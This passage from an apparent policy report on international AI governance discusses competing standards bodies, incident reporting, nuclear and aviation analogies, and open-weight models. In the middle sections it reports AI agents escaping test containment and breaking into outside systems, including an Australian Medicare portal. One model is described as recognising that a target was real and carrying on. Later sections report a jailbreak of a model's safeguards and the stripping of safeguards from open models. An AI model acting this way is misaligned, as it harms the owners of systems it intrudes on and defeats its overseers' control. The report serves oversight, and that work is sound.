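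OpenAI has an interest in a US-led body, because a developer that expects regulation would rather have rules that also bind its Chinese competitors, and would probably prefer its own government to lead the drafting. That interest would lead other governments to look closely at who wrote the benchmarks, but it doesn't make the idea bad, because rules that bind only one side's companies are hard to maintain.

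The harder problem is how much power leadership would give the United States. China might accept a body for which the United States merely provided the chair and the offices, much as members of the testing network accept British coordination. But if leadership meant a veto or control over membership, China would be accepting rules that its main rival could change and it could not. It has even less reason to do so now that it hosts its own organisation. The American government would also have to want to lead such a body.

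### Where governments stand

The United States has shown little enthusiasm for international AI institutions. It objected strongly when the General Assembly approved the Panel's members in February, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). It also did not sign the Paris Call in November.

The US government appears to accept considerable control over AI as long as it exercises that control itself. American officials test new models under voluntary agreements with developers, and this year they have also decided which foreigners may use or examine some of those models. Hárs's July description of the United States as "vehemently against any regulation on AI" is therefore no longer very accurate.

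President Trump's remarks on AI rules in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Taken literally, his condition about China supports an agreement with Beijing, since guardrails that bind both countries would not put either behind. In September, American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for raising AI concerns, which would fall far short of common rules but would be a sensible place to begin.

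China says it wants global rules with the UN at their centre. At the July conference, Xi called for "a symphony of international cooperation" in place of a solo performance by one country. But China did not sign the September 2026 Call, and the foreign ministry's November statement on WAICO was about practical cooperation and shared benefits for the Global South. Chinese leaders talk about safety, but under the organisation they designed, foreigners could not check AI safety in China.

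| Government | Position on international AI rules | Signed the WAICO agreement? | Signed the September 2026 Call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests models at home, opposes "robust regulation" | No | No |
| China | Favours the UN and WAICO, with capacity-building first | Yes | No |
| Russia | Wants rules for technologies that operate across borders, and markets for its own AI | Yes | No |
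| European Union | Enforces its own law and supports common standards | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Britain | Wants to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency | No | No |
| Japan | Supports exchange on risk assessment, but expects national approaches to differ | No | No |
| Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa | Support stronger oversight and take part in China's organisation | Yes | Yes |

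Kazakhstan's reasons are fairly typical of the last group. Its government joined WAICO to gain access to good practice and narrow the technology gap, and it expects common approaches to standards and safe development, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Such a country does not have to choose between the Chinese organisation and the September 2026 Call.

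### A few developer states or everyone

The main argument for a small group is that the United States and China together hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rule that both enforced would cover most of it. Two governments, or five or six, can also agree faster than 193, and they can share sensitive findings with less fear of a leak. The duty to test applies only to countries that have frontier models, so ratification of the biological-weapons rule by a country without them, such as Lesotho, would not make any of those models safer this year.

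If chips are distributed in roughly the same way as capacity, the remaining tenth still amounts to about two million chips, enough for twenty data centres of the size in the earlier worked example. Countries outside the group would also be free to host training that its members had restricted. In a group of two, a single dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could also stop all its work.

Legitimacy matters for practical reasons too. Guterres argued in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). People in Kenya would be as exposed to an engineered pathogen as people in California, and would probably have fewer hospitals to treat them. If two powerful governments wrote the rules, other countries could reasonably suspect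 that the rules protected American and Chinese companies from competition. Those countries might then refuse to enforce the rules at home or to pass on evidence of a violation.

But a large membership is not enough to give an organisation this kind of legitimacy. WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members. They include China but not the United States, and most frontier developers work in those two countries. If 18 members outvoted China and adopted a strict pre-release test, Chinese laboratories would follow it only with their government's agreement, and American laboratories would have no reason to follow it. Huang argues that equal votes give poorer countries leverage, but they give much more leverage over the text of a standard than over the companies that have to meet it.

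One organisation can combine the two kinds of membership, as the IAEA does on its board. Huang would give specialised bodies their own voting rules but keep them answerable to a council of all members. For frontier AI, the countries that host developers could begin by exchanging test results with each other, while all members helped decide what the tests should cover and saw a summary of the results. This seems better than waiting for universal agreement. The first few countries may get used to making decisions without the others, so the founding text should set out how other countries can join the exchange and what information they can see before they join.

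### If both bodies write standards

If WAICO and an American-led body each wrote a strict but different test for whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, paying for both would be a nuisance for laboratories. But some would catch problems with one test that the other had missed.

Having two bodies causes more trouble if one's test is easier to pass. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with a certain task in one attempt out of ten. A test that tries the task once has a 10% chance of detecting this, while a test that tries it five times has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the attempts are independent. The same model could easily pass in Shanghai and fail in Washington, or the other way round, without anyone cheating. Its developer would advertise the pass, and a government that wanted the model cheaply and soon would accept it.

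Trade law might make the choice of body matter more. WTO rules, if they apply to AI models at all, favour international standards only from bodies open to all WTO members. A closed club of developer states would probably not qualify. WAICO's standards might be more likely to qualify because it is open to every state, although its Council has to approve applications. A country could then have to justify using a stricter test than WAICO's.

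The formal standards may also matter less than the models. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread mainly with Chinese technology, since anyone can download and adapt the country's open models at little cost. A ministry that builds its services on one of these models inherits whatever safeguards the developer built in. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models could be made to break their safety rules more easily than comparable Western ones. If WAICO got Chinese developers to test more thoroughly, that could therefore do more for its members' safety than a very good standard that no Chinese laboratory used.

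WAICO's support for open-source AI could make it harder to agree on a serious biological-weapons standard, which would sometimes have to prohibit a developer from publishing a model because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Alicia García Herrero, the third expert in the CEIAS collection, points out that free models have left Chinese developers with very little profit. Weeks of testing by biologists would be an unwelcome expense for them, and an order not to publish would go against the strategy Xi recommended to the world in July.

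### What could connect them

American and Chinese experts could draft one ISO testing method together for both organisations to refer to, instead of each organisation writing its own. The drawback is that ISO's procedure is slow.

*Mutual recognition*, in which one country agrees to accept another's tests or certificates as equal to its own, would be quicker. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's test results on biological weapons risks today, but testers could build some confidence using models that are already public. Chinese and American teams could test the same downloaded model with the same settings and compare scores, as the national institutes did in their joint exercises, and no company would have to reveal anything. If the results matched over several rounds, governments could start by recognising each other's tests for less sensitive risks.

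As a more modest link, two AI bodies could publish the differences between their standards. Aviation has a similar practice. A country that departs from an international aviation standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, and Huang credits this rule with much of the standards' success. The AI bodies could disclose, for instance, that one requires five attempts per task and the other only one. Buyers would then know what a pass from each body meant. This would cost almost nothing, and neither side would have to change its standards.

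Countries that take part in both camps could help with all of this. Kenya is best placed, since it already takes part in the national institutes' joint exercises. It could propose that WAICO adopt the institutes' advice on recording settings and repeating tasks, which is technical enough to avoid most political disputes. Kenya would need its own computing power to run such tests, and WAICO promises its members this sort of help.

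## An international body for incident reports and containment rules

Governments that don't accept each other's safety tests could still warn each other when an AI system breaks into computers abroad. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems several times, in at least one case a foreign government's, and no international rule required anyone to warn the affected country. In October, about 400 scientists proposed an international body that would keep a register of such incidents and set standards for *containment*, which means isolating a model under test from everything outside the test.

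### Who told whom

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. Both companies are American, though Hugging Face has an office in Paris and users around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The team acted quickly after the alert, but another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, and the managers who handled a related problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

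The Australian government waited much longer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

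OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company was responsible for 29 of the 38 days between 12 August and 19 September, and the Australian bureaucracy for the other nine. A deadline for developers would have helped a good deal, but only if Australian officials had also been monitoring the inbox for reports.

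The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. The first official account was a little too reassuring. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the agent's visits to three other Australian sites "entirely normal", but according to the timeline Information Age later drew from the tabled messages, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them.

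Anthropic, also American, found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had identified three break-ins, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that it notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic named neither the organisations nor their countries, so a government can't tell from the account whether any of the victims were in its country. The company later disclosed a fourth case, from January, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*.

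Government testers can lose control of a model too. On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond the permitted targets, and it contained them within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reported that the institute told it on 3 August. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another laboratory's models.

In another case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published, and promised rules for future disclosures. By 18 September, Australian officials were reading a timetable under which the company would publish incidents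 that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though OpenAI would still decide when an incident was ready.

### What the scientists want

The open letter appeared on 13 October with signatories from 34 countries. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Panel. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure to the new body, which would eventually publish the reports so that others could learn from them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader "technology stability board" that would also regulate the testing and release of models.

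The scientists want developers to adopt strict containment now rather than wait for governments. They say new frontier models should start out *air-gapped* (on computers with no connection to outside networks) and under independent oversight. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a month earlier.

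A rule requiring an air gap is easier to verify than most safety rules, because an inspector can check for network connections without judging what the model can do. But a strict rule would make some tests less realistic. The British institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would.

A workable standard would probably require an air gap by default and allow a connection only if the tester watches the run live and can stop it. A starting point could be the internal rule OpenAI has since adopted, which says that after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The standard would also have to bind testing firms and government institutes, because the faulty set-ups in several of these incidents were theirs.

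### Engineering failures and existing law

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Together, these views suggest that a new international body is unnecessary if companies fix their test environments and regulators apply existing laws.

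LeCun is largely right about the causes. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the models had been told they were offline when a configuration mistake had put them online. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reported that the scientists themselves called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

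The models' behaviour still mattered. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an older model recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. In a different incident, a newer model stopped when it realised its target was real. As Anthropic says, three uncontrolled cases can't show whether newer models are safer, but more cases from more companies might.

Even a pure engineering failure is worth reporting. Airlines report metal fatigue and faulty sensors so that other airlines can check their own aircraft. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI had published, and at least one break-in was three months old by then.

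Existing law gave Australia little recourse. Its federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Laws against hacking generally require intent or knowledge, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did. The government now plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose large penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that the government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The European Commission may open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but the AI Act protects Europeans, and a European fine would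 not get warnings to the Australian government any sooner.

### One incident under four reporting systems

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From January 2027, New York will require reports of similar incidents within 72 hours.

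In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that most of them signed sets deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It is unclear how far these duties cover models still in testing.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has no power to demand reports. It has published a common format for describing AI incidents, which governments may adopt, and it runs a public monitor that gathers cases from the press. The Medicare case would have gone as follows under each system, assuming that OpenAI's record of 12 August counts as the discovery and that New York's law was already in force.

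| System | Deadline | Latest date for a report | Recipient | Would the case count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 27 August | State emergency office | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | State regulator | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious breach | 17 August | The Commission's AI Office | Doubtful, since it was an internal test with little harm |
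| OECD monitor | None | None | The public | Yes, once the press reported it |

Suppose the agent had altered hospital records and an Australian patient had died. California and New York would get a report, and the AI Office might get one too, but Services Australia would still have no right to one. California's office may pass reports to the American federal government, but the law doesn't oblige anyone to forward them abroad. Other governments running the same vulnerable software would not be told either. Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, and Services Australia did not know about it.

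The OECD's monitor is useful for counting cases but a poor substitute for first-hand reports, because its entries on these incidents are AI-generated summaries of news stories. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's later investigation found that the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) names two companies that the agents broke into, and its next sentence states that no agents left OpenAI's network. This presumably means that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The AI Incident Database, another public register, lists the Medicare case as incident 1707, with five reports attached. Neither register could have warned Australia, because the Australian government knew of the case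 before either one listed it.

### The nuclear duty to warn

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

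The convention applies when an accident on a state's territory or under its control releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then send further details as they emerge, such as the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather. Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available around the clock.

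The convention lets a state mark extra information as confidential, but not withhold the basic warning. It has no procedure for assigning blame and no penalties, which probably made it easier to sign. Speed takes priority over completeness, so a state should give warning before it has validated all the facts, rather than wait as OpenAI did for a month.

The duty to give notice depends on the state admitting that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there, and no country ever gave notice of one. The stations could at least detect the ruthenium, whereas an AI agent leaves traces mainly in the records of its developer and its victim, and the victim may not be checking its own.

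The treaty also binds governments, which usually run or closely supervise nuclear plants. An AI version would need two steps, because the American government can't warn Australia about an incident that OpenAI hasn't reported to it. Each country would first require its developers to report incidents within a set time, then warn the country affected. The developer should also contact the victim directly, since a government might delay or withhold the warning.

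### How aviation separates learning from blame

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, also sets the rules for international air accident investigation. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. It notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each of them may send a representative. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent another accident. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue whoever was at fault, but in separate proceedings.

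Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. Cockpit recordings and witness statements stay confidential unless an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations. After an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Ethiopia published a preliminary report in 25 days, but it didn't publish the final one until December 2022, and American investigators publicly disagreed with parts of it.

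If the same rules applied to the Medicare case, Australia would lead the investigation and the United States would send a representative. This arrangement suits aviation because the wreckage is in the country where the aircraft came down. In an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. It includes the model's written reasoning, which is the closest equivalent to a cockpit recording. Australian investigators would need either a right to see those records or an American partner willing to examine them, so a joint investigation is probably more realistic.

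Australia also has to reconcile two of its own plans. A company that fears prosecution for failing to prevent harm has a reason to keep quiet about a break-in that nobody else has noticed. But the government's review also recommends exploring protection for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use information about cyberattacks. Under the aviation approach, prosecutors could not use the report itself but could gather the same facts by other means, and staying silent would carry heavy penalties. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Criminal liability could work for concealment, but if it also applied to honest mistakes, companies would probably report few incidents to the register.

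Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. While Services Australia was investigating, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay is reasonable because an early announcement can lead attackers to an unfixed flaw. But if both sides must agree, an embarrassed agency could block publication indefinitely. The new body could instead publish a summary after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and withhold only the details of flaws that are still unfixed.

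### What a shared report would contain

Reporting in two stages would combine the nuclear system's speed with aviation's thoroughness. The first notice could be due within 72 hours of discovery, as in New York. Anthropic roughly met that standard without any legal duty to do so. It identified its three incidents on a Friday and sent its warnings the following Monday. A full report could follow within 30 days.

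| Subject | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| People | Developer, tester, host country and a named contact | Everyone warned so far, with dates |
| Timing | When the activity began and when staff discovered it | Earlier warning signs and why staff missed them |
| Systems reached | Their owners and countries, as far as known | Any found since, and owners whom nobody could reach |
| Harm | Data that the agent may have read, copied or changed | Confirmed harm and repairs |
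| Current state | Whether the agent is still running or still has access | Evidence that the access has ended |
| Model | An identifier, and whether the public can use the model | Which safeguards were off, and why |
| Behaviour | A brief description | What its instructions allowed, whether it recognised a real target, and whether it stopped |
| Security flaws | Enough for the owner to close the gap | Technical details, restricted until the flaws are fixed |

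The entries on behaviour would help address LeCun's objection. After fifty such reports, researchers could see how many incidents came from a bad configuration alone and how many involved a model attacking a system it had identified as real. They would also need reports of near misses, in which containment failed but the agent reached nobody else's computers. Companies could report these to the body in confidence, without a notice to other governments.

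Any unauthorised access to someone else's system should trigger a report, however slight the harm seems, because neither the developer nor the victim knows the harm at first. This need not overwhelm the body with reports. Anthropic's three break-ins involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The number of incidents would grow as companies run more agents, and the body might then need a higher threshold for full reports.

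Federico Fusco, a researcher in Saudi Arabia whose proposal Biometric Update describes, points out that releasing a model with serious hacking ability raises the danger before there is any incident to report. Fusco would have the developer notify a regulator confidentially before the release. Governments could use the same contact points to share these notices, though a developer would be more reluctant to share its release plans than news of an intrusion.

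The body should accept reports from victims as well as developers. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in three days before OpenAI's security team received its alert, so staff who received both companies' records might have made the connection sooner. Comparing victims' reports with developers' reports would also expose developers that don't report incidents, at least when the victim has noticed something. When the victim hasn't, the body would depend on whistleblowers and on outside researchers like those who found the German wiki.

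A register of incidents could open without the American government. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise "early warning systems" for serious cyber and AI control incidents, as Global News reported. But a voluntary register would be vulnerable to the kind of pressure that cut off the British institute's access to new models in September. Only a duty on the host government to report incidents would prevent that. The United States and China both accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents, and a warning about a break-in reveals far less about a laboratory than an inspection would.

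## Which rules must be global and which can stay national

A duty to warn other governments about AI incidents works only if the country where the incident began has accepted it. Many other AI rules work well in a single country. France can decide how employers may use AI to sort job applications without asking Brazil, and Brazil can adopt the opposite rule. Every rule in a treaty takes years to negotiate and leaves governments less free to change course, so they need a way to tell which rules are worth including.

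### The case for common rules

Supporters of common rules rely on three premises: harm crosses borders, developers can move, and competition rewards the laxest state.

Some AI harm crosses borders. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and a pathogen made with a model's help would not stay in the country where the model was trained. But much of the harm people worry about is local. If a company in Lyon uses a biased model to reject job applicants, most of the applicants are in France, and a French court can deal with the company whatever the law is in California. The fact that some harm crosses borders therefore supports common rules for certain dangers but has little bearing on the rest.

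*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with little oversight. A frontier developer can't easily move its data centres and staff, and its old government may still restrict it if it does. Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Governments can also apply their rules to AI sold in their markets, as the European Union does, so a developer gains little by leaving.

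A training run can move more easily than a company. Chinese developers have been renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This was apparently easy until the United States, which controls the chips, tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) then reportedly had to delay its releases. Rules attached to model sales don't help here, because a developer may never sell the model it trains.

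The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments face the same problem with each other. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In an interview that month, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht said that if even one major developer stayed out of a slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk".

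Competition probably does discourage precautions against the most serious dangers, because few customers will pay extra for a developer to prevent an escape that would hurt somebody else. The best counterargument is that customers want safe products too, which holds for defects they notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, so a company might win business by testing more.

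### The case for national choice

Nobody yet knows the best rule, and countries that try different ones can learn from each other. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is especially risky. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for models that meet any one of three conditions: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), or a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations. Outside estimates suggest that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, but ChinaTalk counted four that had reached two trillion parameters. A treaty that relied only on the 10²⁶ threshold would have missed those four models.

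Letting countries experiment with their own rules is less attractive when a failure could kill people in other countries, as a loose rule on biological weapons could. Countries also learn little from each other's experiments unless they measure results in the same way, which is a reason to standardise the tests even where the rules differ.

Societies also want different things from AI. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that policies on jobs and freedoms depend on a country's values, and would therefore limit a global treaty to preventing catastrophe. This limit largely answers the objection that values differ, since no society wants a pandemic, though countries may still disagree about how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. Bayer would also leave human rights out of the treaty so that more governments could sign. Without human rights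 protections, a treaty that required companies to watch for dangerous requests could give governments an excuse to read their citizens' conversations.

Voters must be able to change the law, and a treaty makes this harder because a new government may have to persuade dozens of others to amend it, or else withdraw. But when rules stay national, the people a foreign developer puts at risk often have no say in them. Australians, for example, never had a vote on how OpenAI isolates its tests, and a treaty would at least give their government a say.

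The last argument against global rules is that a bad one is hard to undo. The United States issued its AI Diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and models, in January 2025 and withdrew it in May. Undoing the same rule in a treaty with 150 members could have taken many years. But the effects of failing to act can also be permanent, for example if a developer publishes a dangerous model in the meantime. Governments can also write a treaty so that it expires unless they renew it. The argument is strongest against exact numbers, such as compute thresholds, and fairly weak against a general duty to isolate models under test.

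### Ten countries and one weak link

Some invented numbers show how much one country can matter. Suppose ten countries host frontier development, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious escape. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape somewhere is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Nine of the countries now adopt strict rules and cut their risk to 0.1% each. The tenth keeps its rules loose, attracts the developers who dislike the strict ones, and sees its risk rise to 10%:

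1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.90) ≈ 10.8%

The world is slightly worse off, although nine out of ten countries have become ten times safer. Even if those nine had eliminated their risk, the total risk would still be 10%.

This result depends on the tenth country's risk rising. If it had stayed at 1%, the total would have fallen to 1.9%, and the nine would have removed about four-fifths of the risk on their own. The tenth country's risk has to reach about 8.7% to cancel out the others' gains, which would require a great deal of risky development to move there. The nine therefore have good reason to go ahead without the tenth, provided they also make it hard for development to move there, for example by limiting the chips they sell to that country.

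A country that undermines a global rule may be poor rather than reckless. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, points out that eradication depended on helping countries that could not eliminate smallpox by themselves. Raising the money proved difficult even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. An AI equivalent would be a country with a new data centre of advanced chips and no one qualified to inspect it. Paying for a few inspectors would cost other countries much less than an embargo and would probably work better.

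### Sorting the rules

A rule needs to be global if one country's failure can seriously harm people elsewhere and their own governments can't do much to protect them. The table applies this test to eight kinds of rule.

| Rule | Who suffers if one country is lax? | Can other countries protect themselves? | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment during tests | Owners of computers anywhere | Partly, through better cybersecurity | Global |
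| Security of model weights | Potentially everyone, after a theft | Hardly | Global |
| Incident notice | Victims abroad who don't know about a break-in | No | Global |
| Biological and cyber thresholds | Potentially everyone | Partly, through preparation | Global |
| Privacy | Mainly that country's residents | Yes, by regulating firms that serve their own residents | National |
| Copyright | Authors, including foreign ones | Mostly, by controlling sales at home | National |
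| Speech | Mainly that country's public | Mostly | National |
| Employment | Workers in that country | Yes | National |

Rules on securing model weights should be global because anyone who steals a closed model can use it without its safeguards, sell it or publish it. A country could follow every rule on testing and still expose other countries to a dangerous model by guarding it badly.

Some subjects, such as AI incidents, need both global and national rules. Governments need a common format and deadline for warning each other about incidents, but each can keep its own law on who pays damages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, recommends compatible evidence and investigation procedures "rather than identical legal systems".

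Child abuse imagery is hard to classify as either a global or a national matter, because police and courts have to punish offenders under national law but the images spread worldwide. According to Casper and colleagues, the science of preventing the use of AI for such imagery is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Governments could therefore share technical standards for detection without agreeing on a criminal code.

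Covert political influence is a harder case. One country's loose rules can help a campaign aimed at another country's voters, but a global rule against harmful persuasion would give many governments a pretext for censorship. It seems better to keep these rules national and accept some harm from abroad.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The power to stop a model in an emergency has to be national, since only a government can give an order within hours. But such an order may affect the whole world. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter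 arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, among them Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If this is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company. Rasser cautions against simply accepting Anthropic's claims and faults the lack of any trusted process for checking them.

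The legal basis was also doubtful. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis noting that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. It is therefore unclear whether export law applies. An American customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos after an approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners. Fable returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained while working closely with the US government. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. This trade-off also affects programmers in Nairobi, whose government had no part in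 it.

A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some European researchers wanted large joint investments in European models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that Canada's leader warned of the danger of relying on a few American companies.

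Other governments should not get a veto over such orders, because a dangerous model could do a lot of damage while they deliberated. A common rule could still require the government giving the order to warn the others, share its evidence and review the decision within a week or two. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it could perhaps have checked the Amazon findings over the first weekend.

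### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight release is the hardest case, because a developer can never take back a published model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of the problem. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which publishes open models itself. After release, the developer can't see who uses the model or make anyone install a fix. Users can also strip out the safeguards, and Gomes cites findings by the British institute that this takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. One permissive country can decide for everyone, because people elsewhere can download the model as soon as it appears.

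Tse and colleagues conclude that open models need stricter triggers than closed ones, because an ability that a company could safely offer behind filters and monitoring may be too dangerous to publish. Casper and colleagues want developers to deliberately retrain a model for harm before releasing it, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. Of current safeguards, they consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest to remove afterwards.

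Gomes argues against broad restrictions on downloading models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of them offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Most of the others can't train a frontier model, so they can either rent one from abroad or download one. If governments block downloads without offering an alternative, demand may move to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. The June shutdown strengthened this argument, because no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a ministry's own computers. But being unable to switch off a model is dangerous if it can help make a pathogen.

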